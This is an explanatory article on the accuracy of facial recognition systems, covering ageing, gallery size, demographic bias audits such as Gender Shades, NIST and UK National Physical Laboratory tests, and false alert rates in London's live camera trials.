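Faces change, and a gallery photograph does not. To measure the effect, NIST built a gallery from the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched it with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. Microsoft-4's miss rates show how much the threshold matters:

| Years between photographs | Misses with no threshold (right person not first) | Misses at an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 |
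|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 2–4 | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 4–6 | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| 6–8 | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| 8–10 | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| 10–12 | 1.0% | 16.1% |
| 12–14 | 1.3% | 20.5% |
| 14–18 | 1.6% | 25.9% |

Ageing lowers the right person's match score long before it lowers their rank in the list of candidates, so it affects an agency that relies on high scores much sooner than a detective who reads down the list.

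The choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the time between photos. NEC-2 had a miss rate of 2.7% after 14 to 18 years, no higher than Microsoft-4's within two years. Cogent-3's miss rate rose from 5.8% to 42.1%. NIST did not follow the same people through every interval, so these figures don't isolate the effect of aging. People whom the police photograph again after 16 years may differ in other ways from those they photograph again after one.

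Drug use can make a face change faster. The only real remedy is a new photograph, and one benefit of passport expiry dates is that people have to supply one when they renew. Police cannot call people back for new mugshots on a schedule, so a man arrested once at 20 may still be in the gallery under that photograph at 38.

The best software has nearly closed this gap for good photographs. In the March 2023 results that Neurotechnology relayed, the leading algorithm missed 0.20% of people whose mugshots were taken at least 12 years apart, in a gallery of 3 million. Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 2.86%. For lower-quality border photographs taken at least ten years apart, the figures were 1.23% and 6.82%. All four figures are for a false positive rate of three per 1,000 searches, so they are not directly comparable with the Microsoft-4 results.

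### Twelve million chances of a false match

Grother and colleagues found that, for every algorithm they compared, 18 years of ageing raised miss rates considerably more than increasing the gallery from 640,000 people to 12 million. The pattern is different for false positives.

Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people with probability FMR. The chance that it correctly rejects one stranger is then 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it correctly rejects all N strangers in a gallery is (1 − FMR)^N. The chance that it returns at least one wrong person is therefore 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is the ISO/IEC approximation for FPIR.

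A non-mated search, in which the person is not in the database, returns an average of N × FMR false matches, where N is the number of people in the database and FMR is the false match rate. With 12 million people and an FMR of one in a million, that is an average of 12 false matches per search.

When N × FMR is well below one, the FPIR is almost equal to it, so doubling the gallery doubles the share of searches that return a stranger. Suppose a threshold gives false positives in 0.1% of non-mated searches of a 10,000-person gallery. If the owner adds photographs but keeps the same software and threshold, the FMR stays the same, but the formula gives an FPIR of 9.5% for a gallery of one million and 70% for 12 million.

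The independence assumption is not quite true, because all the comparisons in one search use the same probe. A blurred or very ordinary face may match many strangers while another matches none. The average of 12 does not depend on independence, but because false matches cluster in some searches, more searches have no false match than the formula predicts. NIST also warns that an FPIR measured on one gallery does not apply to another with a different mix of people.

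An owner can keep the FPIR steady by raising the threshold as the gallery grows, and some algorithms adjust their scores automatically to do the same. Keeping the FPIR within a strict limit in a gallery of 12 million people requires an FMR of around one in ten billion, far below the rates in published verification results. Klare argues that NIST should start reporting verification results at an FMR of one in ten million or one in 100 million, because results at one in a million no longer separate the leading algorithms. Even at one in 100 million, about 11% of non-mated searches of 12 million people would return a false positive.

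### Why misses hardly rise with gallery size

NIST's results for large galleries look surprisingly good by comparison. Without a threshold, NEC-2 failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of mated searches of 640,000 people and 0.31% of mated searches of 12 million. NIST found that misses grow roughly as *aN^b*, where *N* is the gallery size and *b* is around 0.06 for some of the more accurate algorithms. At that rate, doubling the gallery adds about 4% more misses. Increasing it nearly nineteenfold, from 640,000 to 12 million, adds about 19%, which matches the increase for NEC-2.

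Both results occur because the best lookalike for any given probe gets closer as the gallery grows. Suppose the closest stranger scores 60 in a gallery of 1,000 and 80 in a gallery of 12 million, and the right man scores 95. He ranks first in both. The larger gallery can push him out of first place only if a poor or old photograph has lowered his score below 80, which happens in few searches.

Suppose instead that he is not in the gallery. The stranger still ranks first in both galleries, scoring 60 in the small one and 80 in the large one. A threshold of 70 rejects the first match and accepts the second. The owner can raise the threshold to 81, but then the system also misses every correct match that scores between 70 and 80.

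In the 2023 results, when the gallery grew from 1.6 million mugshots to 12 million, Neurotechnology's miss rate without a threshold rose only from 0.10% to 0.13%. With the threshold set to keep false positives at three in 1,000, it rose from 0.26% to 0.65%. The best algorithm's miss rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% with that threshold, so the larger gallery now adds very few misses for the leading software at that setting.

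When a detective searches without a threshold, a larger gallery is more likely to contain the offender, who will usually still rank first if present. If the offender is absent, the innocent person at the top of the list will look more like him, so an officer or a witness will find it harder to notice the mistake.

### A scaling law for identification

Most identification methods are never tested on 12 million people. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) offer a way to predict a method's results in a large population from its results in a small one. They measure correctness, the share of people a method identifies correctly when everyone being searched for is in the gallery.

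Their model starts with exact records, such as a postcode, sex and date of birth. If four people share the same details, a guess has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. Correctness is the average of these chances over the whole gallery:

κ = (1/n) × Σ 1/s

Here *n* is the number of people, *s* is the number who share a given person's details (including that person), and the sum runs over everyone. As more people join the gallery, more of them share details, and correctness falls. How fast it falls depends on how the details are distributed. Rocher and colleagues describe that distribution by its entropy, which is the average amount of identifying information, and its tail complexity, which is high when many rare combinations of details exist alongside the common ones.

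The scaling law's two numbers are fitted to accuracy measured in small galleries, and the resulting curve predicts accuracy in larger ones. In the worked example, a method is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000. If accuracy fell by the same 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in gallery size, it would be 61% among 10,000. The scaling law predicts about 21%. Accuracy can therefore be high in a small test and collapse just beyond the gallery sizes tested.

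Face recognition loses accuracy slowly as the number of people grows. On MegaFace, FaceNet ranked the right photograph first about 70% of the time among a million distractors. Rocher and colleagues fitted the law to FaceNet's MegaFace results and predicted that it would still identify 62% of people among all 7.53 billion on Earth. Methods that identify authors by their writing style are about as accurate as face recognition in a group of 100, but their accuracy falls quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people.

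The 62% is a rough guess. The model has no theoretical guarantee for faces, since two photographs of a person are never identical records. For machine-learning methods as a group, its predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points for galleries ten times larger than those measured, and by 23 points for galleries a thousand times larger. The forecast for the whole world assumes a gallery about 7,500 times larger. FaceNet also dates from 2015, and wrong labels in MegaFace may have lowered FaceNet's score.

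NIST's much lower miss rates do not contradict the law. If NEC-2's misses kept growing as slowly up to 7.53 billion people, which nobody has tested, NEC-2 would miss about 0.5% of them. That is far below FaceNet's 38%, mainly because the algorithm is newer and the photographs are better. In both cases, a larger gallery lowers the hit rate only slightly.

Canmetin and colleagues nevertheless use the scaling law to argue that a test with 12 million people is too small, because some systems search hundreds of millions of faces and accuracy could fall much further. For people in the gallery, the evidence from good photographs suggests that accuracy declines slowly. Their warning about false matches is better founded, but it is based on the FPIR formula, not the scaling law. The scaling law applies only when the right person is in the gallery, so it cannot be used to measure the risk to someone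 whose lookalike committed a crime and was never photographed.

### An experiment with artificial faces

NIST's comparisons of good and bad photographs change many things at once, because a webcam picture differs from a mugshot in sharpness, lighting and pose. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, changed one thing at a time. They used software to generate 50,000 realistic faces of people who do not exist, then removed those of children. This let them turn a head or blur a picture by an exact amount and still know for certain whose face it showed.

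For each run, the researchers drew a gallery of 167 faces and a set of 167 probes. The gallery included the people in 83 of the probes but not those in the other 84. The researchers degraded the probes in contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution, searched the gallery with the open-source ArcFace model, and counted every gallery face that reached the threshold ArcFace's developers recommend. They repeated the procedure 256 times.

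Misses rose as image quality fell, and blur and low resolution increased them more than changes in brightness and contrast did. False positives mostly peaked near normal image quality and fell as degradation increased, although very bright or low-contrast images could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was still about one-twentieth of the highest miss rate. Error rates were generally higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women.

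Cuellar and colleagues attribute the peak to the way picture quality affects the scores. A clear picture raises the score of the right person, but it also raises the scores of people who look similar. Heavy blur lowers all the scores, so fewer strangers reach a fixed threshold. They find this worrying because investigators are least likely to question a clear picture.

However, a blurred picture protects a stranger only if the system has a threshold. Detectives usually search without one, and in those searches blur makes the right person more likely to drop off the candidate list, so strangers fill more of it.

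The experiment was easier for the software than a police search in several ways. Each mated probe was an edited copy of the gallery picture rather than a second photograph taken on another day, so there was no ageing or change of expression. Cuellar and colleagues altered only one feature at a time, while a real still may be dark, blurred and taken from above at once. The experiment was harder in another way, because they made the software process pictures in which it could not find a face. They think this makes their results a lower bound on real performance. They also acknowledge that the generator may produce too narrow a range of faces.

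They conclude that face recognition, even in the worst conditions and for the worst-affected groups, remains substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They would allow it as an investigative tool if someone validates and regulates it, and they urge police to be cautious about treating a match as primary evidence. The first three rows below are the error rates they cite, and the last two are NIST's 2019 results for large searches and poor photographs:

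| Task | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, one pair of good photographs | 0.06% | 0.0001% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Firearm comparison | 0.37% | 1.01% |
| Best algorithm, 12 million people, mugshots | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Eight algorithms, wild photographs | 31–38% | 1% |

The top row comes from NIST's verification test, so its false positive rate of one in a million depends largely on the threshold the tester chose. The rate also applies to a single pair of faces. By the FPIR formula, a face search at that FMR would produce false positives as often as the fingerprint comparisons did if the gallery held 1,000 people, and as often as the firearm comparisons did if it held about 10,000.

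The gallery of 167 is too small to reveal this problem. Suppose ArcFace had given a false positive in only one in 100,000 non-mated searches at that size. With 12 million people and the same threshold, the formula gives false positives in about half of non-mated searches. The experiment also could not have confirmed a rate as low as one in 100,000. It included 21,504 searches for people who were not in the gallery. Even if those searches had been fully independent and none had produced a false positive, the result would show only that the rate was probably below about one in 7,000.

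With good photographs, face recognition still compares fairly well with forensic methods when the gallery is large. In a search of 12 million mugshots, the best algorithm of 2019 roughly equalled the fingerprint figures, and the best of 2021 beat them. This does not hold for poor photographs such as NIST's wild images, on which the algorithms gave about as many false positives as the firearm comparisons and missed far more matches. The forensic figures are themselves disputed, as Cuellar and colleagues point out, so beating them would not prove that a method is reliable enough to identify a suspect.

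## Whom does an average leave out?

Most of the error rates cited so far are averages over everyone in a test. An average of 1% can mean that a system fails in one search out of a hundred, whoever is in the picture, or that it fails in one out of ten for a tenth of the people tested and never for the rest. To tell these apart, testers have to label the photographs by group and include enough people in each group.

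### A test of gender labels

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the audit that made this problem famous, tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that label a photographed face male or female. This is a different task from face recognition.

They first checked who was in the existing benchmarks, using the Fitzpatrick scale, with which dermatologists sort skin into six types. People with the three lighter types made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a face recognition benchmark from 2015, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for guessing age and gender. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more even one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The products mislabelled these shares of each group:

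| Group | Microsoft | Megvii | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

For darker-skinned women, two of the three products had error rates closer to the 50% expected from a coin toss than to their own error rates for lighter-skinned men.

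The overall error rate in the bottom row depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, 4.4% of the people are darker-skinned women and 59.4% are lighter-skinned men. If the parliamentary benchmark had the same proportions as IJB-A, and the error rate in each group stayed the same, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

The darker-skinned members came almost entirely from the three African countries, so differences between the parliaments' photographers could have caused some of the gap. However, Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on the South African members alone. The benchmark still can't separate the effect of skin colour from that of other features that vary with ancestry, such as face shape.

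A more important limit is that labelling gender is a different task from recognising a person. A gender classifier chooses between two answers, and a face recognition algorithm can correctly match two photographs of a woman whom a classifier has labelled a man. The 34.7% error rate therefore does not measure false matches or misses in face recognition, or how often a police search would return the wrong woman. *The New York Times* nevertheless headlined its report on the study "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy".

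*Gender Shades* showed that large companies were selling face software with a serious fault that the usual benchmarks could hardly detect. That was a good reason to suspect face recognition software too, because developers train it on similar collections of photographs.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested identification directly by using Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to search 25,000 public mugshots for each of the 535 members of Congress. Rekognition matched 28 of them with somebody else's mugshot, as ACLU attorney Jacob Snow reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018). The test cost $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*.

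Biometric Update called this a false match rate of just over 5%. ISO/IEC would call it a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 5.2%, since the searches were presumably all non-mated. The false match rate under the ISO/IEC formula was about two in a million.

The ACLU found that the errors fell disproportionately on members of colour, who made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only about 20% of Congress. Six of those falsely matched belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus. Roughly 10% of members of colour were falsely matched, compared with 4% of other members. With only 28 errors in total, chance alone would produce a gap that large perhaps once or twice in a hundred tests. But the mugshot gallery may explain part of the gap. If black people were over-represented in it, black members of Congress would have had more potential lookalikes.

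Amazon objected to the threshold. In a reply excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), it said that Rekognition's default of 80% suits general uses but not public safety, for which it recommends 99%. Amazon also ran its own similar test at 99%, with a gallery more than 30 times as large, and Rekognition misidentified no members of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*.

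Both results can be right because they describe the same product at two thresholds. A police force that kept the default should have expected false positives like the ACLU's, while one that followed Amazon's advice should have expected far fewer. By the ISO/IEC rule of thumb, zero errors in 535 searches shows only that the FPIR was probably below about 0.6%.

Neither test measured misses. The ACLU did not search for anyone who was in the gallery, and Amazon's result of zero false positives does not show how many correct matches a 99% threshold would reject.

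The dispute also left open how police used Rekognition. Amazon said customers used it "almost exclusively" to narrow the options for a person to review. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo in January 2019 that it set no threshold. Amazon's test at a 99% threshold therefore did not show how the office's searches performed, and the ACLU's test at 80% understated how often those searches would return a stranger.

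### One NIST study and two readings

The ACLU tested one product on 535 people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, visa and immigration application portraits, and pictures from border crossings.

They found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application portraits, which were of good quality, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. On the mugshots they were highest for American Indians, and higher for black and Asian people than for white people. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults. Miss rates varied much less, usually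 by a factor of less than three.

These false positives occurred on good portraits, so better cameras would not remove most of the problem, though poor lighting can explain missed matches. The study did not investigate causes, but it found that several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the gaps depend at least partly on the faces developers use to train their networks.

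The gaps were much smaller in some of the best identification algorithms, and Grother and colleagues called the false positive differences in a few of them "undetectable". An identification algorithm can correct for a group's higher scores by discounting a probe's scores when they are high against many people in the gallery. A verification algorithm can't make this correction because it has no gallery.

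Critics and defenders of the technology each found support in the study. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) reproduces the announcement, in which Grother warned that it is "usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms" and, in the same sentence, reported demographic differences in most of the algorithms NIST had studied. *The Washington Post* led with the finding that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, depending on the algorithm and the type of search. The ACLU took the study as confirmation from government scientists that the technology was biased.

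In January 2020, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes restrictions on new technology, replied with McLaughlin and Castro's *The Critics Were Wrong*. It argued that the best algorithms are "neither racist nor sexist", citing undetectable differences between demographic groups in identification and the best verification algorithms' low error rates in most groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* counted six suppliers of identification algorithms with undetectable differences, including some that supply the FBI and US border control.

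The critics' factor of 100 compares the groups at the two extremes and does not apply to every product. ITIF's reading is accurate for the algorithms it describes, but those were a minority of the algorithms in the study. A person who might be wrongly matched needs to know which algorithm the police have bought, and they could not learn that from either summary.

ITIF also argued that error rates can differ between groups and still be low in all of them. This is a fair defence of phone locks, but a weak defence of searches in a large gallery. Suppose an algorithm's FMR is one in 100 million for one group and one in a million for another, and the gallery holds a million photographs of each group. By the formula, counting only matches within a person's own group, about 1% of non-mated searches would return at least one false match for the first group and 63% for the second.

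NIST now has a leaderboard that lists each verification algorithm's false match rates by age, sex and region of birth, and updates it as developers submit new algorithms. The German supplier Cognitec has its highest false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over. That rate improved between a 2018 version and one from 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Few women in that group are likely to appear in police searches, but a border agency or a bank may have many of them among its users.

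### The algorithm behind British police searches

Police forces across the UK were still using an old version of Cognitec's software in 2025 to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025), in which the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, described an independent test of the algorithm.

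*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes the test itself. The laboratory used photographs that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 from 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided into six groups of about 30,000: Asian, black and white men and women. "Asian" here mostly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

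With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches, or 99.91%. It did almost equally well for every group, so a report that gave only this number would have contained no sign of bias. The differences appeared in the 3,914 non-mated searches. The table gives the share that returned at least one wrong person, by the group of the person in the probe:

| Group | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
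|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Misses in mated searches, everyone | 8.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

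At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it was only about five times as high, but the gap had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. Lowering the threshold can therefore make a system look fairer by the ratio of the two rates and less fair by the difference between them. The factor of 100 is also very uncertain. There were about 800 non-mated searches for white women, so their rate of 0.1% represents about one false positive, and one more would have halved the factor. The rate for black women is better established, although it comes from only 60 women. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for photographs like these is probably between about 5% and 15%.

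At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the misses became unequal. The algorithm missed 17.0% of black men, 9.5% of white men and 1.0% of Asian men. A miss spares the person in the probe but harms whoever wanted them found. A false positive harms someone in the gallery, because the police may then treat them as a suspect. That person is usually from the same group as the person in the probe.

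The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. With a threshold of 0.70, black women would be 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list, down from 37% when all groups are searched for equally often. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. But black women made up only about 1% of the arrests it used, so their share of the wrong matches would still be about nine times their share of the searches. Asian men were 7% of the arrests and would be 27% of the wrong matches, while white men were 69% and would be 29%. These estimates assume the test's evenly balanced gallery. The real gallery presumably has many more white men, which would raise their share of the wrong matches.

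The volunteers' photographs were also far better than most stills from security cameras. The real gallery is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so searching it should produce more false positives at the same threshold.

The laboratory would call a system equitable at a given setting if the differences between groups were not statistically significant. That is a weak standard when the groups are small. At a setting of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory considered the variation too small to assess as significant. A test with hundreds of black women, instead of 60, might have shown that the difference was real.

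### What the police did about the threshold

The Home Office wrote that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. It also wrote that at the setting police use, which it did not name, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, or with no threshold. At 0.80, about one in ten searches for a black woman who was not in the gallery returned somebody else. If the 99% comes from those results, the "limited set of circumstances" includes the setting police normally use.

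Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold for a potential match, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

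The 56% and 14% figures count all potential matches, right or wrong, so the fall between them doesn't show how many correct matches were lost. On the volunteers' photographs, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 removed all the false positives and lost fewer than 8% of the correct matches. Forces probably lost a larger share than that, because police stills are usually worse. The council would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct to judge whether the benefits of the lower threshold outweighed its harms.

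The public learned of the bias more than a year after ministers did. *Biometrics* (Lord Hanson, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the dates. The Home Office received initial findings between March and October 2024, and its ministers first heard of the bias that October. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October, and the Home Office published it on 4 December. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

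The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every match. It has also bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA, which the laboratory tested. According to Hanson, police can use the replacement with no statistically significant bias. Whether they do will depend on the threshold they choose. The laboratory found no false positives for any group with the old algorithm at a threshold of 0.90, but the police chose a lower one.

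### Does naming a company help?

Companies sometimes respond to a public audit much faster. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii all released new versions of their gender classifiers within seven months of *Gender Shades*. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested these versions on the same portraits, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered:

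| Company | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (named) | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

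The gap for darker-skinned women shrank at all three companies named in the first audit. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, had error rates for darker-skinned women much like those of the three named companies a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too.

The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment. There are no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell whether they had improved. The companies weren't randomly assigned to be named or left out. The named ones also knew what kind of portraits the auditors used, so they could have worked on those in particular. Even if they did, the work was unfinished, because IBM's error rate was 17% for one group, against 4.4% overall.

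Amazon rejected the findings. In *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood (2019) called them "misleading" and argued that a test of gender labels cannot measure the accuracy of face recognition. He was right about that, and the same point applies to *Gender Shades*. But Amazon also sold the gender labels, and his argument does not rebut the findings about their accuracy.

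The three named companies ran their classifiers as online services, so they could replace a faulty version for their customers by updating their own computers. The Police National Database is harder to change because the customer has to install the new version. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its 2025 product contains a newer algorithm than the one in its 2024 NIST entry, but the police were still searching with version 5.5. In November 2026, nearly a year after the Home Office published the test, the UK's police inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*.

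## How can a street system be right about almost everyone and wrong in most of its alerts?

Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist, a small gallery of people the police are looking for. Police usually park a camera van in a busy street. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) draws up a new watchlist for each deployment and deletes it afterwards, according to its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. The software alerts officers if the similarity score between a passing face and one on the watchlist reaches the threshold. An officer then compares the two pictures and may send colleagues to stop the person.

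Hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist, so almost every search is non-mated. Even a very low false positive rate can then produce more false alerts than true ones.

### Eight wanted people and fifty strangers

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software finds 80% of wanted people and gives a false alert for one in 1,000 of everyone else:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.8 = 8
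- False alerts: 49,990 × 0.001 ≈ 50

Officers receive about 58 alerts, and about 86% of them are wrong. But the software is right about 99.9% of the 50,000 people, because it makes only 52 mistakes, counting the 50 false alerts and the two wanted people it misses. A broken system that never gave an alert would score even higher, at 99.98%, because it would make only ten mistakes.

With fewer false alerts, the same street looks like this:

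| False alert rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 8 | 14% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 8.3 | 8 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 8 | 94% |

If *p* is the base rate, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, then

share of alerts that are right = (1 − FNIR) × p / [(1 − FNIR) × p + FPIR × (1 − p)]

The share of alerts that are right is the rate of true alerts per passer-by divided by the rate of all alerts per passer-by. In this example, most alerts are right when the FPIR is below about one in 6,250.

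The share of alerts that are right depends on the base rate as much as on the software. If the system with one false alert per 6,000 people scans 50,000 passers-by and 100 of them are wanted, 91% of its alerts will be right. If only one is wanted, 9% will be. A longer watchlist doesn't necessarily help, because the FPIR grows with the number of photographs on it. Adding people who are unlikely to visit the street mostly adds false alerts.

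The results of a Met deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020 were close to the first row of the table. According to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, the system scanned 8,600 faces and gave seven false alerts and one genuine one. That is one false alert for roughly every 1,200 faces, but seven out of eight alerts were wrong.

### One set of trials, several error rates

The Met held ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Two researchers from the University of Essex watched the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, from the control room and the street. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) records 46 alerts, 42 of which the researchers could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26. Four people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, of whom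 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

These few events support very different headline numbers:

| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that an identity check confirmed | 8 of 42 | 19% right |
| Alerts that no identity check confirmed | 34 of 42 | 81% "wrong" |
| People stopped who were the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 64% wrong |
| Alerts that officers dismissed | 16 of 42 | 38% wrong |

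Davies (2019) reported the second row as a finding that 81% of the suspects flagged were "innocent". Fussey and Murray had warned against this reading, because nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers dismissed or the four people who got away. If all 20 of those alerts were right, only 33% of the 42 alerts were wrong. It is very unlikely that all 20 were right, since some of the dismissed alerts paired people of obviously different ages or sexes. If officers were right to dismiss all 16, at least 71% of the alerts were wrong.

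The 38% uses a definition from a review of South Wales Police's trials, which counted an alert as a false positive if the officers who looked at it judged it to be wrong. By that definition, the 14 people whom police wrongly stopped in London count as true positives. The rate therefore measures how often officers disagree with the software, and it falls if they become more willing to believe it.

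The police and their evaluators preferred to divide false alerts by the number of people who passed. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports an evaluation of four of the Met's deployments that put this rate at about 0.1%, or one in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 people. The evaluation also found that the system recognised about 72% of the people it should have. The 0.1% is the relevant figure for a shopper who isn't wanted, because it is their chance of setting off a false alert. But an officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are right, which can't be worked out from the 0.1% without the base rate.

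Even a correct match could come from an out-of-date watchlist entry. Fussey and Murray found that the system sometimes flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Police then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the watchlist. Every percentage in the table would either count such an alert as a success or leave it out.

### Volunteers in the crowd

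Mansfield, a scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, tested a newer version of the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police were using. In July and August 2022 the laboratory sent 405 volunteers, including police cadets, past the cameras at four real deployments in London and one in Cardiff. About 132,000 members of the public passed the same cameras. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when.

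None of the volunteers was on the police's watchlists. The laboratory instead replayed the video later against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so any alert for a volunteer was false. It then added the volunteers' own photographs and counted how often the software found them. Each test covered about 4,000 walks. Because a shorter watchlist gives fewer false positives, Mansfield divided the first set of rates by 17.8 to estimate what police could expect with 10,000 photographs:

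| Threshold | Volunteers found | False alerts, watchlist of 178,000 | Expected false alerts, watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,100 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.64 | 79% | none | below 1 in 25,000 |

The fourth row became the headline result, with 89% of wanted people found and one false alert per 6,000 passers-by. That false alert rate is based on only twelve alerts, which seven volunteers set off. When the laboratory ran the same software on still photographs, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why. A few more people like that among the 405 would have changed the headline result considerably.

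The still photographs also show how much accuracy the software lost on the street. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first out of 178,400 photographs in every search. In the crowd, the same algorithm missed between 6% and 21% of the same volunteers.

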